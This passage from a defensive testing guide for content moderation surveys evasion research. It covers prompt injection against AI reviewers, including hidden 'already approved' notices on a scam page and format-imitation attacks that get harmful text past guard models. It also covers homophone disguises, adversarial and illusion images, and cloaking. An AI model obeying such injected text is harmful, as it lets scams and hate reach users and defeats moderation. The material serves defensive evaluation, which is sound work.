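Shen and colleagues report that working on a copy of the classifier made the attack 13 to 21 times faster and required only one query to the real classifier per text. Those figures leave out the thousands of queries needed to build the copy. An attacker can easily make that many queries to a moderation service that anyone can use. On a social network, the attacker would have to post thousands of texts, half of them hateful, and would probably lose the accounts. A copy trained on fewer texts is still useful. The attack on TweetHate succeeded 23% of the time with only 100 training texts and 47% with 4,000.

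None of the three targets was an LLM reviewer, which might be harder or easier to copy.

### A word list and LLMs on the same disguised text

Tests of LLM reviewers usually leave out keyword filters, so they can't show how much better an LLM handles the same disguise than a filter does. In *ToxiCloakCN*, however, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested both on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. They disguised each sentence once with homophones and once with emoji. Each time they aimed to replace 30% of the content, which they judged enough to disguise a sentence without making it unreadable.

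Each reviewer's score is its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and non-offensive sentences. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on the original sentences and 0.727 on the homophone version. A trained classifier fell from 0.625 to 0.582. The word list, which flagged any sentence containing a listed word, fell from 0.300 to 0.003.

The last figure, 0.003, is hard to believe as a macro F1 score. A filter that flagged nothing in this balanced set would score about 0.33, because it would be right about every non-offensive sentence. The 0.003 may be the F1 score for offensive sentences alone, in which case the list found almost none of them.

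The comparison was also unfair to the word list. Xiao and colleagues chose offensive sentences that contained words from the list, and preferred non-offensive sentences that contained them too, so the list flagged a lot of permitted text even when nothing was disguised. The direction of the result fits what is known about keyword filters, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a well-maintained filter would perform on a real platform.

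GPT-4o's own results depended heavily on the prompt. On the emoji version, it scored 0.754 with Chinese instructions and only 0.621 with English ones.

Xiao and colleagues added pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, hoping it would help the models because a homophone has much the same pinyin as the word it replaces. They conclude that this made every model worse on the homophone version, but they report that GPT-4o's score on that version rose slightly with Chinese instructions, from 0.727 to 0.741. Its score on the original sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763.

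*Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) tested models on sound-alike insults from real posts. A pinyin-based prompt did recover lost accuracy, but telling the models to reason step by step made them significantly worse. The two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest, if pinyin helps stronger models with disguised text but interferes on ordinary text. An operator who tries a pinyin prompt should measure accuracy on both kinds of text.

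### Flagging the code itself

An LLM that can't decode a message might still detect that it is coded. Wan and colleagues tested this on 7,744 Chinese Google Maps reviews, 900 of which contained coded language. They gave five LLMs a definition of coded language and some examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best overall, finding 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92%, but only 67% of its flags were correct.

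Coded reviews are far rarer in practice than in Wan and colleagues' collection, which they enriched by searching for known codes. Among 5,391 restaurant reviews not selected this way, they found only 19, or 0.35%, that used coded language. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors at the same rates on 100,000 ordinary Chinese reviews as on the enriched collection, it would find about 280 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the search also added uncoded reviews that were easy to mistake for coded ones.

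Even the correctly flagged reviews would not all be violations. Many of these customers disliked the food and disguised their complaints because they feared pressure or retaliation. A rule that blocked coded language would remove honest reviews along with any scams.

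## Testing text that addresses the reviewer

The changes tested so far all disguise a violation, but a submitter can instead leave the violation as it is and add text addressed to the reviewer's model. This is called prompt injection, and it is possible because the model receives the policy and the content as one sequence of tokens.

The added text can order the model to return a certain verdict or make a false claim, such as that a compliance team has already approved the ad. It can also be harmless material that makes the submission look ordinary without mentioning the review, or it can imitate the format of the operator's own request so that the model judges something other than the ad. None of these methods works on a keyword filter, because it only matches terms and doesn't follow instructions.

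The main drawback of rewording is that some readers no longer understand the message. Injection avoids this because web pages and emails can contain text that software extracts but people don't see, so the audience still gets the original offer. On a platform that accepts only plain text, the injected passage will be visible, so the tester has to check whether people still take the offer seriously.

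### A scam page with hidden approvals

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page whose author had tried to influence an AI ad reviewer. It published the full account in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its "Buy Now" button led to a checkout on another site. The author had hidden messages in the page's code telling an AI ad checker that a compliance team had already validated the ad and instructing the checker to approve it.

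Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on one page. The page's author had repeated much the same message in text too small to see, in text the same colour as the background, in encoded form and in several languages, and had used a script to add more after the page loaded. This repetition makes sense if the author didn't know what the reviewer would receive, because software that extracts all the text from a page will pick up some of the hidden copies, while software that works from a screenshot will miss most of them.

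Unit 42 documented an attempt to bypass AI ad review but knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, although it described the case in a heading as the first real-world "bypass." Even if the ad did run somewhere, the reviewer might have approved it without the hidden text. Determining whether the text made a difference would require submitting the same page to the same reviewer with and without it.

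Getting content past a moderator was the third most common purpose in Unit 42's data (9.5% of cases), after producing irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 does not give the total number of cases, and its parent company sells protection against such attacks.

### How common attempts are

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to classify whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it. People checked the results. A phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most matches came from research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

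The confirmed cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI crawlers away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files. Most appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who had not used the advanced techniques in recent research. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so it is unclear how many cases that represents.

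Some coverage reported these attempts as successes. AI News (2026) wrote that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* is more careful. It compares Google's study with one by the security company Forcepoint and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains.

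The best source for how often web pages contain prompt injections is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues list getting content past a moderator among the purposes they found. Unit 42 may have seen more of it because a security company's monitoring presumably covers more malicious sites. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and would miss a page that shows its injection only to an AI reviewer. Both studies began by searching for known phrases, so they could have missed a simple false claim of approval. An operator would learn more about attacks on its reviewer by searching the submissions it receives.

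Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether real injections work. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2% and closed commercial models in 0.6%. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it.

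The format of the page had a large effect. Across all models, the injection succeeded 3.9% of the time when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when they kept the HTML, probably because HTML contains signs that the author hid the passage. The rate was 0.2% for the raw server response, but about a quarter of those runs produced an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model.

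These rates are a poor guide to what a determined scammer could achieve. Many of the injections were crude instructions telling web crawlers to do things like output random numbers, and none had to overcome a policy against the page's content.

### Cloudflare's test of notices in code

In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' scripts on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. The notices were meant to persuade an automated reviewer that the script was safe. To test whether this works, the researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in total.

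Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes three of its unnamed models as "frontier" and four as cheaper, faster "non-frontier" models. In the first round, which used short snippets of code, the notices mostly made the models more suspicious. The second round used much longer scripts with the notices scattered through them.

The effect depended on the model and the number of notices. One non-frontier model detected 90% of the scripts without notices and 67% with 20 or fewer. Another detected fewer scripts with any number of notices than with none. In other cases, large numbers of notices increased detection. With 1,000 notices, a third non-frontier model flagged 91% of the scripts, and one frontier model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76%.

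Cloudflare concludes that notices are best at helping a file evade detection when they make up a tiny part of it. The average detection rate was 67.3% without notices, 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter.

File size could explain much of this pattern, because 20 notices are a large share of a short script and a tiny share of a long one. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the notices. The scripts in which notices made up less than 1% of the text therefore probably included many long ones that the models would have missed anyway, while those in which notices made up more than a quarter were probably mostly short ones that the models would have caught anyway. Comparing scripts of similar size avoids this problem, and in one size group, adding 20 notices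 raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. The fall from 90% to 67% is also harder to attribute to size, since it apparently compares the same scripts with and without notices.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few notices can fool at least one cheap model, but weaker evidence that a particular proportion of notices works best. Hiding malicious code in a large amount of ordinary library code worked much better than adding notices. Some of that effect may come from the test itself, because the researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code in files that didn't need shortening.

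With 1,000 notices, two of the frontier models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection by share of notices. On a live platform, the effect of such answers depends on what the system does when it can't read a verdict. If it lets the item run, the attacker succeeds without persuading the model.

All 100 scripts were malicious, so the experiment could not measure false blocks. At 1,000 notices, writing them in Russian raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points. If that model treats Russian comments as a warning sign, it might also flag harmless code by Russian-speaking programmers.

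### Whether newer models resist it

Several studies have tested injection on models that grade or screen documents. These tasks resemble moderation because the model judges a text whose author wants a particular result.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five older judges. The most effective attack on four of them was a program that kept revising the injected text, which succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus (25.3% to 45.7%) than against the small open models. The fifth judge, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, was slightly more vulnerable to a direct order (60.1%) than to the program (58.2%).

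*LongPIBench* (2026) includes a test of résumé screening. Without any injection, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each gave the attacker's preferred result 5% of the time. A plain instruction raised this to 12% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-4.1. Text that falsely claimed authority raised it to 76% and 98%.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific papers that contained injected text. Among papers that had originally received low scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the scores of 77%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, raised those of 76%. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection on models that write compliance documents. The injections succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 84% to 90% on three small open models.

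Each row of the table compares two models within the same study.

| Task and type of injection | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening, plain instruction | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-4.1: 18% |
| Résumé screening, false authority | GPT-4o: 76% | GPT-4.1: 98% |
| Paper review, score raised | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 77% | Gemini 3 Flash: 76% |
| Compliance documents, average of several types | GPT-4o: 56% | Claude Sonnet 5: 11% |

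The newer model was much more resistant in only one of these comparisons, and in that comparison the two models also came from different companies. An operator therefore can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

Claude Sonnet 5's results also varied by type of attack. Orders to override the task never worked on it, and three other types worked 5% of the time or less. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* also tested "falsification", which worked on GPT-4o every time. If Claude Sonnet 5's average weights these five types equally, falsification must have worked on it about 45% of the time. If these attacks planted false facts, as their name suggests, they fit the résumé results, where false authority worked far better than an instruction. Even a model that has learned to ignore orders in the text it reviews still has to use the facts in that text.

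Results can vary nearly as much with the material and the prompt as with the model. The same study of paper reviewing found that injection raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 96% of low-scoring papers from one conference but only 26% from another. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on model judges, cites a test of 12 models in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An operator should run the test with the prompt it actually uses.

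Success rates were much lower in a public competition to manipulate AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, which is still about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in some scenarios, conceal it, which is harder than changing a verdict.

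### Imitating the review format

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports the test closest to moderation. It tested five guard models, which developers train to decide whether a text is safe, including Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard. The attack's success rates count only harmful texts that each guard had flagged before the attack.

Bare instructions did little, getting at most 7% of the flagged texts past four of the guards and 20% past the fifth, ShieldGemma. False claims that someone had already approved the content, or that a guard had already judged it safe, also did poorly. They succeeded 6% to 19% of the time on Shieldstral, a guard with three billion parameters.

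Imitating the format of the review request worked far better. Kanwat tried 52 variants on each guard, and the best one for each got more than 90% of the flagged texts through. Picking the best variant afterwards exaggerates what an attacker would achieve on the first try. But one type of imitation that Kanwat chose before the main test still succeeded at least 70% of the time on every guard. It also worked on gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives its policy in a separate part of the input that the content can't enter.

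Kanwat's explanation is that the imitation led the guards to judge a harmless passage supplied by the attacker instead of the real content. They did not appear to have judged the harmful text itself to be safe. When Kanwat made the attacker's passage harmful too, the attack succeeded at most 14% of the time on four of the guards. The change made little difference to ShieldGemma's results, so the added text probably affected it in some other way. ShieldGemma had also missed 72% of the harmful texts before the attack, so its near-total failure afterwards concerns only the 28% it had caught.

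False claims of approval had little effect here, but false claims of authority were highly effective in résumé screening. The guard models here are trained for a narrow classification task, while GPT-4.1, which screened the résumés, is a general assistant. The tasks also differ, because nothing in an ordinary résumé contradicts a claim that the candidate is excellent, while a request for help with a crime is plainly harmful no matter who supposedly approved it. An ad for miracle glasses may fall between these cases, particularly if a general-purpose model reviews it and the policy makes exceptions for approved advertisers.

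Kanwat tested fairly small guards, with at most 20 billion parameters, on harmful texts from public test sets, not from ads or listings. Anyone using this attack in an ad would also have to hide the imitation from customers or accept that it would look strange to them.

### Harmless filler

Some attackers give the reviewer no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, describe a fake cloud storage warning that contained hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter. They also describe a fake health insurance message that contained a hidden, gentle story about colleagues revising a guide. In both cases the attacker apparently hoped the harmless text would make the whole message look legitimate.

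Bertiger and Wescott classify this as prompt injection, although the hidden text contains no instructions for a model. It works more like a good-word attack on a spam filter, in which ordinary words offset suspicious ones. The newsletter attacker copied a whole passage from a type of email that usually gets through, and so didn't need to work out which individual words would help.

Sublime's system caught both emails and identified the irrelevant story in the second as an attempt to evade filters. These two successes are weak evidence of its detection rate, because a company can publish examples it caught but may never learn about those it missed. Bertiger and Wescott also write that injections in the form of direct commands make up less than 1% of what they see, but they don't specify what they are counting.

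In Kanwat's experiment, filler made of ordinary harmless text, with no instructions and no imitation, got 41% of the flagged texts past Llama Guard 3 but only 4% past Shieldstral. Shieldstral did much worse when the attacker could experiment. A search program with access to Shieldstral's scores and up to 300 tries per item got 35 of 50 items (70%) through using harmless text, compared with 28% on the first try. Attackers in the spam-filter tests also did better when they could see the results of their attempts.

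### What to submit in a test

Harmless filler can change a verdict, so a test of injected instructions should include filler for comparison. The tester should submit each violating item unchanged, then with the injected text, and then with filler of the same length in the same place. Suppose 10% of the items pass unchanged, 40% pass with a false claim of approval and 35% pass with filler. Filler alone raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points and the claim adds only about 5 more, so teaching the model to distrust such claims would leave most of the increase in place.

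The tester should try each type of injection separately, since a reviewer that resists instructions in the text may still accept false claims or judge the wrong passage. Tests on web pages and emails must use the same software that prepares the content in normal operation, because that software determines whether the model receives hidden text.

Some of the permitted items should contain text addressed to AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues assembled a wider collection of about 15,400 injections from Common Crawl and two other sources. Roughly 4,100 of these were attempts to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,100 were attempts to identify bots. Advertisers may have such notices on their own sites. A reviewer that rejected every page containing them would score well against injection but block honest businesses.

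## Testing images and landing pages

An ad for slimming tea might show a waist beside a tape measure, with a line of text across the picture and a link to a shop. The model reviewing the ad can misread the image, perhaps because the seller used faint, slanted lettering. It can also read the picture and the text correctly but miss the claim they imply together. Or the shop's server can send the platform a page of tea recipes while sending customers a scam page. A better model may help with the first two problems but not the third, because the model never receives the page customers see.

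### Pixel changes that people don't notice

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, so a 512-by-512 image contains 786,432 values. Suppose changing one value by a single step, too little to notice, lowers a classifier's violation score by a millionth. If the effects add up, changing all of them lowers the score by 0.79, enough to turn a near-certain block into a pass. Real models are more complicated, but an attacker who has a model's weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each value, and one who sees only verdicts or scores can search by trial and error.

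Commercial detectors were vulnerable to altered images years ago. In one test in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), 54% of altered pornographic images passed Microsoft's Azure detector, the weakest of those tested. One of the paper's methods could produce an altered image with 50 queries.

Newer vision models have the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack on commercial image-editing models that normally refuse sexual pictures. The researchers made 100 altered versions of ten such pictures, with embeddings that resembled those of dolls or teddy bears, and the models usually accepted them. These filters protect an editing tool, so the result doesn't give a miss rate for ads. Platforms tend to resize and compress uploads, which can undo very small changes, so testers should submit altered images through the normal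 upload route.

### How spammers altered pictures in practice

Spammers who alter images to get past detectors don't need to hide the changes from viewers. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese social platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for pornographic images that spammers had distorted to evade detection and used to advertise something.

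A spammer's picture has to carry contact details, and enough of it has to stay recognisable to attract customers. The search tool therefore kept images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran the suspicious images through four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

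After the researchers excluded every image that all four detectors caught, 4,353 images remained. Of these, 35.6% passed all four detectors. The best detector caught 39.7% of the 4,353 images and the worst caught 28.5%. These rates make the detectors look weaker than they were because of the exclusion.

About half of the images had added visual noise, 35% had the explicit parts covered, 25% were rotated, and 19% were blurred. Yuan and colleagues applied some of these distortions to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees hid it from detectors much better than rotating it by 90, perhaps because their training data contained few pictures at odd angles.

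The researchers also looked for images that passed all four detectors with changes too small to see, and found none. Their tool would probably have found such images, since it caught 196 of 200 that the researchers made themselves. The images they searched date from around 2018, and tools for making invisible changes have improved since then. But a tester who tries only invisible changes would miss the cruder ones that spammers are known to have used.

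Spammers also disguised the contact details with hollow, semi-transparent or handwritten lettering, which text-recognition software handles poorly. A standard scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but the scanner in WeChat, the app that customers would use, could. One image showed different content on a white background than on a black one. A tester should therefore view each image as the platform's app displays it and check that the reviewer's software receives the same picture.

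### Messages hidden in optical illusions

Image generators can arrange the details of a harmless scene so that they also form a word or symbol. For example, the rubble in a picture of a ruined street might spell a slur when seen from a distance. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 1,860 such pictures by combining 62 images of hateful slurs or symbols with 30 scene descriptions.

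Three members of the team checked whether people could recognise the message in each picture. They saw it immediately in 1,031 pictures and only after blurring or shrinking the picture in another 540. The team discarded the rest and ran the remaining 1,571 through six image classifiers and nine vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The table lists five of the fifteen models, with the share of these pictures each flagged and its results on the same slurs and symbols shown plainly.

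| Reviewer | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (classifier) | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation model (classifier) | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Q16, an open classifier for unsafe images, caught more of the hidden messages than any other system tested, but missed at least three-quarters of them. GPT-4o's results are the clearest evidence that the illusion itself prevents detection, because the model caught every plain message and almost none of the hidden ones. OpenAI's moderation model caught only one of the 23 plain slurs and one of the 39 plain symbols, so hiding them made little difference.

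Prompting LLaVA-Next to look for a hidden pattern step by step raised its detection rates to 10.2% and 9.0%, the highest of any vision-language model tested. But when asked to name the message, it identified only 1.5% of the slurs and 0.2% of the symbols, so it probably hadn't read the message in most of the pictures it flagged. The models also recognised no more than a tenth of hidden digits, so the problem was not limited to hate symbols.

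Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the component that converts an image into an embedding. In CLIP, which many open models use for this, illusions of the same scene had similar embeddings whatever message they contained. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, which usually describe the obvious scene. The internals of GPT-4o and Gemini are not public, so this explanation is less certain for them.

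Blurring removes the details of the scene and leaves the larger shape. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and then increased the contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But all these pictures contained hate, so the rates don't measure how many harmless illusions the models would flag.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included harmless illusions of digits in its tests and scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Methods that used a single fixed filter, such as blurring, reached at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own system makes seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one and one that shows only edges, and learns which to rely on. It compares these versions with a library of known slurs and symbols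 processed the same way, and a separate component classifies the picture as harmful or harmless.

This system scored 93.2% overall and passed 90.6% of the digits. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 96% of the hateful pictures and wrongly blocked about 9% of the harmless ones. The single-filter methods did not use GPT-4o, so their poor scores don't prove that blurring would cause many false blocks with GPT-4o. The test also did not include ordinary photographs, which far outnumber illusions on any platform.

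### A claim made by picture and words together

The slimming-tea picture shows a waist and a tape measure, which no rule forbids. A caption such as "see you in two weeks" is also harmless on its own, but together they promise rapid weight loss. To test whether the system misses such violations, a tester can take pairs that break the policy only in combination and submit the image alone, the text alone and then both. The tester also needs permitted pairs that use the same pictures or captions.

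*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with real Chinese shopping listings. The images often contain both a visual cue and printed words, and sellers may have cropped out a disclaimer or blurred a banned term. But the benchmark does not distinguish listings whose parts violate a rule only in combination from those where one part is enough, and it tests the listings' text and images separately.

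The researchers started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images for six kinds of product: body shaping, women's health, height growth, men's health, weight loss and health supplements. They removed duplicates, grouped similar items and took up to 60 from each group. They ran models of various sizes on this sample and discarded every item on which all the models agreed. This removed the easy items, along with any that every model got wrong in the same way.

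Experts in advertising law labelled the remaining items. If an expert's label differed from the predictions of three leading models, an expert labelled the item again without seeing the predictions. If the new label still differed, the item went to five experts, and their most common answer became the label. The final set has 2,833 texts and 13,961 images.

In the single-rule task, the prompt contains only the rules for one kind of product, with about five possible labels. In the combined-rule task, it contains the rules for all six kinds, with 26 labels after the researchers merged overlapping rules. A listing can have several labels. An exact match means that the model assigned all the correct labels and no others, and a partial match means that it assigned at least one correct label. The table gives results for images, using the combined rules without worked examples.

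| Reviewer | Single-rule: partial | Single-rule: exact | Combined-rule: partial | Combined-rule: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 27% | 64% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 | 59% | 23% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 22% | 71% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 20% | 53% | 51% |
| Human experts | 69% | 51% | not reported | not reported |

On text with single rules, DeepSeek-R1 had the best partial score (55%) and GPT-4.1 had the best exact score (32%). Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are more useful for understanding what makes the task hard than for judging how well current models do it.

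Scores rose in the combined task even though the prompt was about six times as long. Xu and colleagues conclude that unclear boundaries between rules cause more trouble than long prompts. That is plausible, but merging rules also makes the scoring easier. If two overlapping rules both cover a listing and the model names only one, it gets a partial match under the separate rules but an exact match once they are merged, even though it is no better at judging the listing. This probably explains much of the jump in exact matches. Because the scoring is easier, Gemini's 71% can't be compared with the experts' 69%, which comes from the single-rule task.

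Adding examples of permitted and forbidden content to the combined rules had mixed effects. GPT-4o's partial score on images rose by one percentage point, while Claude 3.7's fell by 1.5 and that of MiniCPM-V2.6, a small model, fell by seven. A longer, more explicit policy may not work better, so operators should test each wording.

These scores count any wrong label as an error, so none of them is a miss rate. A model that gives a forbidden listing the wrong violation label would still block it, while one that labels it permitted would let it through. The researchers examined the causes of 100 of GPT-4o's errors. In 79, the model found the relevant content but failed to connect it with the right rule or misunderstood the rule. Only four came from distorted or covered images.

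Exact matches rose from 29% to 33% when GPT-4o described each image in words and GPT-4.1 applied the rules to the description. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, exact matches fell slightly, so the choice of the second model may matter as much as separating description from judgement.

### Why implied medical claims divide experts

A listing for a joint cream might show an elderly man leaving his walking stick at the foot of the stairs, with the words "Back to your old self by Sunday." It names no disease and promises no cure. One expert may consider this a claim to treat arthritis, and another ordinary exaggeration. The answer depends on what a typical customer would infer, and the seller has chosen words they can defend as innocent. The answer may also depend on facts outside the listing, such as whether the cream is a licensed medicine.

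In Xu and colleagues' test, the experts' labels exactly matched the reference labels for only 57% of texts and 51% of images. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the experts, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images. The researchers take these values as evidence that the labels are reliable, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

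On such listings, a reviewer's disagreement with a single expert is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is wrong. The tester can have several experts label each listing. The tester can then report disputed cases separately and compare how often the reviewer disagrees with the experts to how often the experts disagree with each other. If the experts often disagree about which rule applies but rarely about whether to block the listing, the tester should measure the decision to block.

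### Serving the reviewer a different page

In cloaking, the scammer's server first checks who is visiting. Any web request reveals the visitor's network address and usually a browser name, and the page can run a script to learn more. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists checks on whether the browser name belongs to a known crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically), whether the address belongs to a data centre or security company, and whether the visitor runs scripts. Some servers also wait for a click or check that the visitor arrived through the ad.

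A scammer's server can show a harmless page, such as a blog about tea, to visitors who look like reviewers and the scam to visitors who look like customers. The scammer can also show everyone the harmless page until the platform approves the ad, and then replace that page with the scam.

When a scam site shows reviewers a harmless page, a keyword filter finds no banned terms and an LLM correctly judges the page harmless. If 40% of scam pages hide successfully this way, even a perfect model can catch only 60% of the scams by reviewing landing pages. Ads that an earlier stage never sends to the LLM limit detection in the same way. Both kinds of reviewer can still use evidence from outside the page. A keyword filter can block a known scam domain, and an LLM may notice an implausible promise in the ad.

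### How common cloaking is

The most detailed study of cloaked ads, *Cloak of Visibility*, is now ten years old. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) obtained ten cloaking programs from underground sellers, priced from $167 to $13,188. Some came with lists of IP addresses to avoid. One seller charged $350 a year for a list of about 54,000 search-engine crawler addresses, updated twice a day. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies.

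The researchers then built a detector that visited each page with 11 combinations of browser and network, such as a phone on a mobile connection and Google's crawler, and compared the results. It was 95.5% accurate on about 95,000 labelled pages, but that figure overstates how well it caught cloaking because most of the pages were uncloaked. The detector missed 18% of the pages labelled as cloaked. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the uncloaked pages, partly because some sites had changed between visits or failed to load.

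The detector flagged 4.9% of Google ads for health and software keywords that scammers often target. If its error rates were the same on these ads, about one in six of those it flagged was not cloaked, but it also missed about as many cloaked ads, so the true share was still close to 4.9%. It flagged 11.7% of search results for luxury goods. Invernizzi and colleagues did not track whether Google later removed the ads, so these figures are not miss rates for Google's whole review.

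About half of the cloaked ads required the visitor to run scripts, 21% checked for Google's address or crawler name, and 18% required a click. For 61% of the cloaked ads, the server changed the page's content without redirecting the visitor, so a reviewer that only looked for suspicious redirects would have missed them.

More recent counts cover phishing, in which fake sites steal passwords or payment details. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis in which 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits (ready-made packages for setting up such sites) included cloaking. It also cites an earlier study of 112,005 live phishing sites, in which the share using cloaking rose from 23% to 34% between 2018 and 2019. Cloaking may have become more common, but the figure for kits may also be higher because a kit can include cloaking code that its buyer never switches on.

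Cloaking is also available as a service. The security company Varonis describes one such service in *1Campaign* (2026). It was built for running malicious Google ads, and its developer has maintained it for more than three years. According to Varonis, it gets ads past Google's screening and sends real customers to pages that steal passwords or cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *This new cybercrime platform lets hackers run malicious Google Ads* reports that reviewers and scanners get a blank page. VPN Central's *1Campaign Cloaking Service Powers Malicious Google Ads Evading Detection for Years* reports that one campaign let through 10 of 1,676 visitors, or 0.6%. This secondhand figure covers a single campaign and measures how strictly the service filtered visitors, not how many ads got past Google. But it suggests that a few test visits could easily all receive the blank page.

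Changing the crawler's browser name may not be enough to get the real page. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) studied suspicious mobile ads by copying the profiles of real phones and replaying sensor readings to make each simulated phone appear to be in someone's hand. It explains that the ads' suspicious behaviour might otherwise never appear. Detection models have improved much faster than methods for reaching the real page. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey, concludes that most methods for detecting malicious links still seem powerless against cloaking, even though their models keep improving.

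### Pages served specially to AI crawlers

The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that the security company SPLX had demonstrated a variant called "AI-targeted cloaking". SPLX built a website for a fictional product designer. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI crawlers received a version full of negative comments about her. The server only had to check the name each browser or crawler gave. This was a controlled demonstration, so it doesn't show how many real sites do this.

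Some AI systems are harder to recognise. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers put unique markers in web pages, then used the markers that appeared in each chatbot's answers to identify the visitor that had fetched the page for it. Some chatbots used a crawler with a declared name, such as DuckAssistBot for Duck.ai. Others visited under generic browser names, and Claude obtained pages through another company's search engine crawler. To target chatbots that use generic names, a scammer would need another clue, such as the network address.

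For an ad reviewer, it matters which program fetches the page. If the platform's usual crawler takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, the scammer only has to recognise that crawler. If the model browses the page itself, the scammer may have new ways to detect it. A server that detects an AI reviewer could also send it a prompt injection that customers never see. But a plain harmless page would usually work better for the scammer, since some models treat a page as more suspicious when it contains text addressed to them.

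### Finding out which part failed

When a scam ad passes review, the tester should compare the page the reviewer received with the page a customer gets by clicking the ad on an ordinary phone, then give the customer's version directly to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks that version, the problem is in the crawler, and a new model won't help. If the reviewer passes it, the model has misread the page or misapplied the policy. The tester should repeat the comparison after the ad has run for a while, in case the scammer has replaced the page.

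Operators can also test the crawler on its own by sending it to a site they control and recording what it reveals. *PhishParrot* cites a study of 23 security crawlers, which found that they were easy to recognise because they had too few distinct browser profiles and network addresses.

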